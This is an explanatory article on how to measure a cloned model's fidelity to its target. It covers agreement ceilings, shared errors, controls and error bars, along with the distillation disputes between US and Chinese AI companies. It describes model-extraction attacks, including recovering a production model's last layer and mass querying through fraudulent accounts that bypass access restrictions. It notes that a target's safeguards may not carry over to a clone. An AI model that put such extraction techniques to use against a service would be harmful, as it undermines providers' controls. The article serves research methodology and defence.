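$$\text{KL}(f \,\|\, g) = \sum_t f(t)\,\ln\frac{f(t)}{g(t)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target's and the clone's next-word probabilities is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the target assigns 0.9 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Sydney", while the clone assigns them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.2)$, or about 0.037.

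The expected divergences of the individual tokens add up over a whole reply. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 5 over 500 tokens, so a typical reply from the target is about 150 times ($e^5$) as probable under the target as under the clone. Two models that are almost indistinguishable at any one token can therefore be easy to tell apart from a page of text.

An experimenter can feed the clone and its target the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to possible next tokens at each position. This method doesn't work directly if the models divide text into different tokens, and many commercial services show only a few of the probabilities or none.

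With multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can measure ordinary fidelity without having to compare differently worded answers. Suppose a target and a clone each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 810. Their agreement is 81%, compared with the 65.3% we would expect if their errors were independent, so their chance-corrected agreement is 0.45.

The experimenter can also look at which questions the models get wrong. If their errors were independent, both models would miss about 40 of the 1,000 questions. Suppose they both miss 120, and choose the same wrong option on 90 of those. That is 75% of their shared errors, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. This is stronger evidence of a connection than the 81% overall agreement, but it doesn't measure how the clone writes or whether it could have produced the answers without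 seeing them listed.

When only text is available, the experimenter can ask each model the same question many times and test whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. Suppose each model names a fruit 100 times, and the target says "apple" 60 times and the clone 40 times. If both models had the same probability of saying "apple", a gap at least this large would arise about 0.5% of the time. For longer replies, the experimenter chooses a score for how different two sets of texts are. They then pool the replies, split the pool at random many times, and count how often a random split scores at least as high as the original split between target and clone.

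*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses two-sample tests like this to audit services that sell access to language models. Its dataset contains a million replies from five models. Some come from quantized versions, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory, and some come from the same models served by different companies.

A customer who pays for a particular model can use such a test to check that the service provides it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tests three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the test distinguished the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini's and GPT-5's from the official models' answers, on both competition maths and hard science questions. A service could pass and still not be faithful, since the test covers only the answers sampled.

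Equality is a poor standard for a clone, however. Almost every clone differs from its target somewhere, so with enough samples the test will reject almost every clone, good or bad. In the fruit example, the two models differed by 20 percentage points over 100 replies each. With 10,000 replies each, a difference of 2 points (51% and 49%) would give the same p-value. Because the p-value depends on the number of samples as well as the size of the difference, the experimenter should report the difference itself.

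### The target's agreement with itself

Because the target's replies vary, even an exact copy would sometimes disagree with it. Group the replies to a prompt by meaning, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the target gives answer $i$ and $q_i$ the probability that the clone does. If we draw one reply from each model, or two from the target, the chances that they agree are

$$A_{\text{clone, target}} = \sum_i p_i q_i \qquad A_{\text{target, target}} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

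An exact copy has $q_i = p_i$, so it agrees with the target as often as the target agrees with itself. A target that answers "yes" 94% of the time and "no" 6% of the time agrees with itself on about 89% of pairs of replies, so a perfect clone would also score about 89%. This ceiling comes from randomness in the replies, unlike the retraining ceiling for image classifiers, which comes from randomness in training.

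Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target agrees with itself on 88% of prompts. A clone agrees with it on 80%, and a control model on 76%. The control started from the same base model as the clone and learned from answers to the same prompts, but another model wrote those answers. The clone's 80% looks fairly high until we compare it with the other two figures. Of the 12 points between the control and the ceiling, the clone covers 4:

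$$\frac{80 - 76}{88 - 76} = \frac{1}{3}$$

This is the scaled score with self-agreement as the ceiling. Estimating it precisely takes many prompts. If the experimenter used 1,000 prompts and we treat the clone's and control's results as independent, the 4-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points. Even if we knew the ceiling exactly, the true score could be anywhere from 3% to 64%. With 10,000 prompts, the range narrows to 24% to 43%.

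Self-agreement is the score of a perfect copy, but it isn't the highest possible score. A clone that always answered "yes" would agree with the target above 94% of the time, more than the target agrees with itself. A clone can therefore gain fidelity by being less random than its target, which makes it a worse copy. Measuring how often the clone agrees with itself exposes this, because

$$\frac{A_{\text{target, target}} + A_{\text{clone, clone}}}{2} - A_{\text{clone, target}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

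The right-hand side is zero only if the two models give every answer with the same probability. In the invented example, if the clone and control also agree with themselves on 88% of prompts, the left-hand side averages 8 points for the clone and 12 for the control, so the clone's distance from the target is again a third smaller than the control's.

The ceiling depends on the prompts and the sampling settings. Two samples from the same model may agree on nearly every arithmetic problem and almost never on the plot of a short story, so the experimenter should report results for each kind of prompt separately. The experimenter should also collect the two samples from the target close together in time, since a company can replace the model behind a service without changing its name.

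### Style and capability

People recognise a chatbot partly by its style, such as how long its replies are, how it opens them, whether it uses headings, and how readily it apologises. A clone can learn these habits from relatively few replies because every reply shows them, whereas any one fact or method appears in only a few. A clone can therefore sound like its target long before it can match the target's abilities.

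*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Imitation improved their style, their persona and how well they followed instructions, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers hired online to rate the replies had trouble telling the imitations from ChatGPT. The paper attributes much of the remaining difference to a large gap in quality between the base models. It also suggests that a company with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's persona and behaviour.

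To distinguish style from capability, an experimenter has to measure them separately. In the invented results below, judges see one reply from the target and one from another model and guess which is the target's. If they can't tell, they are wrong half the time.

| Model | Judges guess wrong | Maths problems solved | Target's wrong answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before imitation | 5% | 40% | 10% |
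| Control, taught by another model | 20% | 55% | 14% |
| Clone | 45% | 57% | 15% |
| Target, second sample | 50% | 80% | 70% |

The clone matches the target's style almost perfectly, so someone rating style alone would have called it an excellent copy. Its maths improved by 17 points, but the control's improved by 15, so any competent teacher would have produced most of the gain. The clone repeats hardly more of the target's mistakes than the control does. The target needs its own row because its answers vary, and it repeats only 70% of its own mistakes, as the last column shows.

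Since 2023, developers have moved from imitating chat replies to copying worked solutions and demonstrations of tasks. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in November 2026, describes several such projects, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one, from late 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, from February 2026, researchers used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to do the planning. Reuters concludes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper one.

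Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning in its own research. It also says that a model distilled from a leading one can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If this is right, the pessimistic 2023 result no longer describes what imitation can do. But Anthropic publishes no figures for this research and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Uplift is also a gain in accuracy, which is weak evidence that a clone resembles its target.

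The same report says that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to distilled models. By Anthropic's account, then, a clone might match Claude on programming tasks but respond differently to requests that Claude refuses. A fidelity test should include such requests as a separate group, because they would barely affect an average over mostly ordinary prompts.

### Errors that unrelated language models share

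Shared mistakes are good evidence of copying only if unrelated models seldom share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong (75% in the multiple-choice example). It found that different models' errors were correlated. The correlation was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between models that were individually more accurate. The results were similar for overall agreement and for agreement on questions that at least one model got wrong.

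The link with accuracy matters most for judging clones, because a successful clone is usually accurate. Suppose a clone gives the same wrong answer as its target on 75% of the questions both get wrong, while a group of weaker controls averages 45%. If controls as accurate as the clone average 68%, most of the 30-point gap comes from the difference in accuracy and isn't evidence of copying. Controls from the clone's own developer, built on the same base model, would be even better.

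Shared errors can have innocent causes besides hard questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* notes that some wrong answers are closer to being right, so better models may prefer them. Mistakes in the answer key also make models appear to share errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of the 1,000 questions in the earlier example, and both models answer all 20 correctly. Both would be marked wrong on those questions, with matching answers. Without them, the models match on 70 of 100 shared errors instead of 90 of 120. As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors, so the experimenter should check the questions behind a high score by hand.

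Similarity between models also affects how they judge open-ended replies. Goel and colleagues, who had one language model judge dozens of others, argue that such similarity undermines the use of AI systems to oversee one another. A judge that shares a misconception with the clone may accept a wrong reply as equivalent to a right one. Using several judges from different developers and having people check a sample of their decisions reduces this risk.

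### Recovering one layer exactly

All these measures compare behaviour, because an outsider normally can't see the target's parameters. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary access to recover the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of $d$ numbers, $h$, into a score for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, by multiplying it by a matrix $W$:

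$$z = Wh$$

A vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens, while $h$ has only $d$ numbers, a thousand or so. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only $d$ independent directions, however many prompts the attacker sends. The attacker learns $d$ by collecting more than $d$ lists and counting those directions. The value of $d$ was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The directions also determine $W$ up to multiplication by an invertible matrix $A$, which the attacker can't determine because $(WA)(A^{-1}h) = Wh$.

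Unlike most claims about a clone, this one has a definite answer, which OpenAI can check because it knows the width of its models and has the true matrix. It would find the $A$ that brings the recovered matrix closest to the real one and measure the remaining difference. Choosing $A$ gives some freedom to fit, but not enough to produce a match by accident, because with $d = 1{,}024$ and 50,000 tokens, $A$ has about one million entries and $W$ has about 51 million.

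Carlini and colleagues also recovered the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The attack can recover this layer's matrix exactly, but an attacker would also need the layers that compute $h$ to have a working clone.

### The distillation disputes

Since 2025, American AI companies have repeatedly accused Chinese ones of cloning their models by distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's inexpensive R1 model (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, OpenAI had not backed such accusations with a detailed explanation. Just Security reported that in February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had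 bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. This claim describes how DeepSeek obtained the outputs but doesn't establish how closely any DeepSeek model resembles OpenAI's.

Anthropic gave more detail the same month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It says it caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that within 24 hours of a new Claude release, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model. That shift is good evidence that someone wanted the newest model's answers, but the post doesn't compare any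 answers from the three companies' models with Claude's.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes much larger campaigns, including over 151 million exchanges between May and July that it attributes to Alibaba. It also says that Alibaba used the results to distill Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but again gives no measurement of how closely those models resemble Claude.

The counts also don't show how much material went into training. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi, while saving at least some of them for training. Zhipu, another of the accused companies, used most of some three million exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* cautions that such counts come from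 the providers and that nobody has independently verified them.

The forwarding would also mislead anyone measuring resemblance. A tester who compared "Kimi" with Claude through Moonshot's service might be comparing Claude with itself and find agreement close to the self-agreement ceiling. If the developer has published the suspect model's weights, the tester can avoid this problem by running the model from those weights.

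On 30 September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Its evidence was also traffic. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports up to 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and similar prompts from over 15,000 users in all. OpenAI said it couldn't tell whether all the users belonged to one group, but it linked a core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

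Business Today suggests that the campaign may have helped to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. The two busiest days came after the release, so requests from those days can't have shaped K3, but requests from earlier in July might have, and later versions could have used all of them. The numbers are small compared with Anthropic's, but the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 examples were enough for a training set. Separately, the White House science office alleged in July that Moonshot had used data from Claude to improve K3, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026).

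Moonshot had not publicly answered OpenAI when The Register covered the story, according to Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema*. The Chinese government had already replied to an earlier accusation. On 8 September, the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been mining American models since 2024, as Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reported. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times. That description of distillation is true, but it doesn't address the accusation, because the accusers also call distillation legitimate and object to unauthorised,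 covert use of it.

A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Benchmark scores can't settle this because, as SCSP points out, convergence doesn't establish its cause. SCSP estimates from a chart that the gap on one capability index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025.

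Traffic logs can show that someone collected the target's answers and, if the attribution is right, who it was, but not that the answers were used to train a particular model or made it resemble the target. Outsiders also have to trust the company that holds the logs. The documents Reuters reviewed are better evidence of training because in some of them the developers say which answers they used, but the documents are evidence only about the models they describe.

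A measured resemblance, by contrast, could show that a suspect model has peculiarities of the target that comparable models lack, but not how it acquired them. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so a developer can train a model on a target's outputs without querying the target. A suspect might also have learned from the target's text on public websites, or from a third model that had copied the target. Resemblance also can't show whether the developer had permission to use the target's outputs.

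Combining the two kinds of evidence would make a stronger case. If a company collected the target's answers about coding between two releases, its later model's resemblance to the target should have grown more on coding than on other subjects, and more than that of unrelated models over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspect's agreement with the target on shared coding errors rose from 62% to 74% between releases, while that of equally accurate controls rose from 60% to 63%. The suspect gained 9 points more than the controls. If its extra gain on history questions was close to zero, general progress would poorly explain the 9 points. The accusers are well placed to run this test, since they have the target and know the dates and subjects of the queries.

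## What a report of cloning success should state

In the distillation disputes, the companies published query counts but no measurements of resemblance. Academic papers on cloning do publish measurements, but they often omit the information readers need to compare them, as Oliynyk and colleagues found in their review of 47 papers on cloning image classifiers. No measure of success appears in all 47. Accuracy is the most common, and fidelity is often missing. Only a small minority of the papers specify what their attacker knows and can do, and some of those never test the attacker they describe.

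The review sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. The attacker may have one of four kinds of data, ranging from pictures like the target's training data to no real pictures. The clone may have the same architecture as the target or a different one. The target may return labels, probabilities or explanations, such as a map of the regions that most influenced its answer. That makes $4 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ combinations. A quarter of them have no papers, and more than half have at most three each. In the largest group, the attacker has unrelated pictures, the clone has a different architecture and the target returns only labels. This group contains at most 11 papers, two of which don't describe the architecture well enough to be placed with certainty.

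Basic facts about the models are missing too. Six papers omit at least some of the target architectures, and four omit some of the clone architectures. Only seven state whether the target was pretrained. Of these, one reports training it from random weights, three from pretrained weights, and three both. In the other 40, a reader can't tell whether the clone and target started from the same weights.

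### The published recommendations

Oliynyk and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's data, knowledge of the architecture, access to outputs and use of pretrained models, because each affects how hard the attack is. Probabilities give the attacker more information than labels, and a matching architecture or pretrained weights make cloning easier.

The review also recommends reporting accuracy and fidelity together, along with the target's own accuracy. A clone with 85% accuracy is close to a target at 86% but far behind one at 99%. Readers can also use the two accuracies to calculate how much agreement to expect from independent errors. For transfer, the review advises borrowing established tests from research on adversarial examples, since cloning papers have used very different perturbation sizes.

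The review's rule is to compare an attack only with others whose attacker has the same knowledge. If one attacker has real photographs and another has none, the first may score higher because of the photographs rather than a better method. The comparison should also use the same target, or one of about the same accuracy, and the same unmodified test set. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) does not rank cloning methods across papers, partly because the baselines differ in strength.

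Researchers should also run ablations, which remove or replace one part of an attack at a time. For example, if an attack selects its queries with active learning, they should repeat it with random queries. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the selection helped. An ablation explains why one clone is better than another, but it can't replace a control model, because both clones learned from the target.

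Finally, the review recommends that researchers publish negative results and that conference organisers encourage this, so that others don't spend time and computing power on the same failures. If only the most successful groups publish, the published scores are also biased, just as they are when one researcher reports only the best of many clones.

### What the control experiments add

The review's recommendations don't include control models, repeated training runs or error bars. The additions below are inferences from the experiments described earlier, not taken from any published standard for cloning research.

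Most importantly, a report should give the control's score on the same inputs beside every score of the clone. In the Instagram experiment, for example, the smaller clone's fidelity was less than a point above its control's.

Researchers should also fix the rule for choosing a clone before the final test, and publish both the rule and the number of clones they chose from. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the reported score is typical or the best of many.

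If a paper uses an attack's success as evidence about the clone, it should give four success rates, for the clone and the control, each with and without feedback from the target. With only one rate, readers can't tell whether the attack succeeded because the clone resembles the target or because the attack was tuned using the target's feedback.

### Counting the queries

Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs. If an attacker is allowed 50,000 queries but the clone stops improving after 8,000, reporting only the budget would make the attack look less efficient than it is.

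A report should go further than the review's advice to count validation queries and give separate totals for training the clone, choosing its settings and tuning the attack afterwards. If two attackers each use 6,000 queries but one uses 1,000 of them for tuning, we can infer less about the clone from that attacker's success.

A single query can be hard to define. Some services explain their models' decisions with a counterfactual, a small change to the input that would reverse the decision. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application might tell the applicant that a salary 500 higher would have led to approval. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) clones such models by requesting a counterfactual for an input and then a counterfactual for that counterfactual. Each starting input therefore takes two requests, so counting only starting inputs would give half the actual number of queries.

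The service may also run its model many times to produce one explanation. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* therefore recommends saying whether a total counts the attacker's requests or all the target's internal evaluations. An attacker cares most about requests, which the service charges for and can limit. The internal total better reflects the owner's computing costs and the amount of work that produced the released information.

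The same paper recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries, and comparing how many queries different attacks need to reach the same fidelity. The plot is useful because more queries don't always increase fidelity. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cloned a language model with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. For two of the four attacks they tested this way, fidelity fell sharply at 10,000 queries, although the clones' accuracy on the benchmark tasks held steady or improved slightly. Reporting only the 10,000-query results would have hidden the higher fidelity that these two attacks reached with fewer queries.

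### Error from the choice of test inputs

A measured fidelity depends partly on which inputs happened to be in the test. For a fidelity $F$ on $n$ independent inputs, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}}$$

At 93.5% fidelity on 10,000 inputs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.935 \times 0.065/10{,}000}$, or about 0.25 percentage points. The 95% interval is the measured fidelity plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 93.0% to 94.0%. If the inputs come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, this formula underestimates the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error for such tests, which accounts for similar results within a group.

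The clone's own interval doesn't answer the more important question of whether it agrees with the target more often than the control does. Suppose the control scores 93.0% on the same 10,000 inputs. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error for the difference of

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{clone}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{control}}^2} \approx 0.35 \text{ points}$$

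The 95% interval for the clone's half-point advantage would then run from −0.2 to 1.2, so the result would be inconclusive.

But the scores are related, because both models faced the same inputs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses an exam as an example. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, the second may just have had easier questions. The ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better if both sat the same exam.

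A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between the models on each input. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only the clone agrees with the target on input $i$, −1 if only the control does, and 0 if both or neither do. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of these differences, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

as *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) sets out for comparing language models. Suppose that only the clone agrees with the target on 200 inputs, and only the control on 150. The other 9,650 inputs don't separate the models. The standard error is about 0.19 points, and the interval for the half-point advantage runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The same 20,000 answers now show a small but real difference between these two models.

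Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference because the same inputs tend to be hard for different models, which is also why unrelated models share so many mistakes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calls this improvement "free" because it needs no further testing. The paper recommends publishing the difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the two models' scores. A reader can't calculate the paired error from the two fidelities alone, so the researcher has to report it or release the answers to individual inputs.

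### Variation between training runs

The calculations so far describe one clone and one control. They can't show what would happen if the attacker trained again with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Testing one clone on a million inputs would measure its fidelity very precisely, but it wouldn't measure how much fidelity varies from one seed to another.

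In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao repeated every attack 100 times for each number of queries, with new queries and new starting weights each time. They reported the average agreement and its standard deviation across runs. If two attacks have the same average, they prefer the one with the smaller deviation because it is more reliable for an attacker who makes only one attempt.

*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that similar averages can come with very different spreads between runs. It tests attacks that clone graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as products that people often buy together. At a small query budget on one shopping dataset, the Realistic attack had an average fidelity of 67.9% and DFEA_III had 66.7%, but their standard deviations over three seeds were 45.4 and 14.2 points, respectively. Three runs of 94%, 94% and 16% would give roughly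 the figures for Realistic, so its average may not be close to the fidelity of any clone it produced.

Three runs are also too few to estimate an average well. For DFEA_III, a standard 95% interval for the mean would extend about 35 points on either side of it. Researchers who can do only three runs should list all three results, which takes less space than explaining the interval.

Clones with similar fidelity may also give different answers to the same input. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, made thousands of variants of a clone by randomly switching off a small share of its neurons. In predicting who earns more than $50,000, the variant that differed most from the original clone gave a different answer for 8% to 10% of people, even with no more than 3% of the neurons switched off. Between 20% and 74% of people received a different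 answer from at least one variant.

The second range is less alarming than it looks, because it covers 5,000 variants at a time and can only widen as researchers add more. The variants also came from a single clone, so they don't show how much retraining would change the answers. Agreement between separately trained clones measures this more directly, and researchers also need it for the retraining ceiling.

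The randomness of a language model's replies adds another source of variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* separates this prediction noise from the data noise caused by the choice of questions. In its comparisons of different models on MATH500, a mathematics test, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Collecting several answers to each question would therefore help more than adding a few questions.

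### A model results table

Suppose an attacker clones a classifier of ten kinds of bird. The target is 94.0% accurate, was trained from ImageNet weights and returns only labels. The attacker doesn't know its architecture, has different photographs of the same ten kinds, and starts the clone from ImageNet weights too. The control has the same architecture, starting weights and photographs as the clone, but is trained on human labels.

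The attacker uses 20,000 queries for training, 2,000 for choosing the learning rate and 1,000 for tuning the attack, or 23,000 in all. In the test without feedback, the attacker sends the 1,000 tuning queries but discards the replies. The rule, fixed in advance, is to keep the learning rate with the highest validation score and train five clones and five controls with it. All the figures are invented, and each except the standard deviation is an average over the five runs. The test set has 10,000 photographs, and the attacks use 1,000 others.

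| Measure | Clone | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| Fidelity | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Standard deviation of fidelity across runs | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Agreement between separate runs | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Target's 600 mistakes repeated | 45% | 30% |
| Attack success without feedback | 40% | 28% |
| Attack success with feedback | 75% | 70% |

The clone's advantage in fidelity is 2.0 points. Variation between runs gives this difference a standard error of about 0.35 points ($\sqrt{0.6^2/5 + 0.5^2/5}$). If the paired error from the choice of photographs is 0.19 points, the combined standard error is about 0.40 ($\sqrt{0.35^2 + 0.19^2}$). With five runs of each model, the 95% interval is about 1.1 to 2.9 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from training, so training two more clones would reduce it more than adding a thousand photographs.

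The advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the 0.3-point difference in accuracy is too small to explain it. With agreement between clones as the ceiling, the scaled score is $2.0/3.5$, or 0.57. The clone repeats 270 of the target's mistakes and the control repeats 180, which also suggests that the clone learned something particular to the target. An abstract that gave only the clone's 93.5% fidelity and 75% attack success would suggest a much closer copy, because it would omit the control's 91.5% and 70%.

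### Two benchmarks from 2026

Since the review appeared in August 2025, at least two benchmarks have put parts of this into practice. *GraphIP-Bench* gives twelve attacks the same queries and budgets, states what data each attacker has, and reports accuracy and fidelity over three seeds. It also reports how long each attack takes.

The language-model benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues cites the review and follows its advice to compare attacks under matched conditions. It tested six attacks on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each using 1,000 queries and starting from the same smaller Llama. The benchmark scores accuracy on standard tasks separately from fidelity, which it measures by how similar the clone's replies are to the target's. The separation mattered because two attacks, SeqKD and Model Leeching, were almost equally accurate, at 61.10% and 61.05%, but had fidelity scores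 of 0.337 and 0.073. Model Leeching trains on short answers extracted from the target's replies, so its clone learns little of how the target writes.

Neither benchmark's main comparison of attacks includes a control trained without the target's answers. The language-model comparison also omits the smaller Llama's score before the attack, so readers can't tell how much of the clones' 61% was there before the attack. That benchmark does use unrelated models as controls when testing a method for detecting clones. The method didn't consistently rank the clones above the unrelated models, which the researchers couldn't have discovered by testing only clones.

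### Commercial targets, costs and misuse

Much of this information is unavailable for a commercial service. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the owner may change the model without notice and keep its training data secret, which can make some measurements impossible. Copying a commercial model, even for research, may also damage the owner's legal protection, because the law they describe protects models as trade secrets. They still recommend testing attacks on real services under conditions that stay fixed during the test, because laboratory results can't show how dangerous an attack is in practice.

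A researcher can detect some changes to the target by sending the same few hundred inputs at the beginning and end of the experiment. If the answers differ by more than the service's usual randomness, the clone may have learned from two different targets. The report should give the dates and the advertised model version, and say "unknown" where the training data are secret. In that case, several controls trained on different plausible datasets would show how much the result depends on the training data. It is sensible to measure resemblance on a laboratory target and use the commercial service to test whether the attack works in practice.

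The time needed to train controls is a more serious objection for some attacks than for others. On seven of the datasets in *GraphIP-Bench*, most attacks took a few minutes or less on one graphics processor, even at the largest budget, so five controls would add little time. The Realistic attack took over 16 hours on one dataset, so five controls that each took as long would add more than three days. Training a control requires no replies from the target, which saves query fees, but a control for a language-model clone may need replies from another model instead.

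Researchers who can't train five controls can train one and say that its run-to-run variation is unknown. They can also skip the control if they report only how often an attack succeeds, tuning included, and don't present that success as evidence of a close copy.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend releasing code so that others can reproduce the results, but warn that this could make attacks easier. When a model proves especially vulnerable, they advise following established disclosure practice. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested only openly available models, which avoids exposing a particular company, but the code they released still gives attackers working tools.

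The risk in publishing comes mainly from code and from the prompts or queries that work against a named service. Readers need control scores, seed variation and query totals to judge whether the clone resembles its target, and these help an attacker much less. A researcher can publish every figure in the results table while withholding a dangerous query list until the service's owner has had time to respond.
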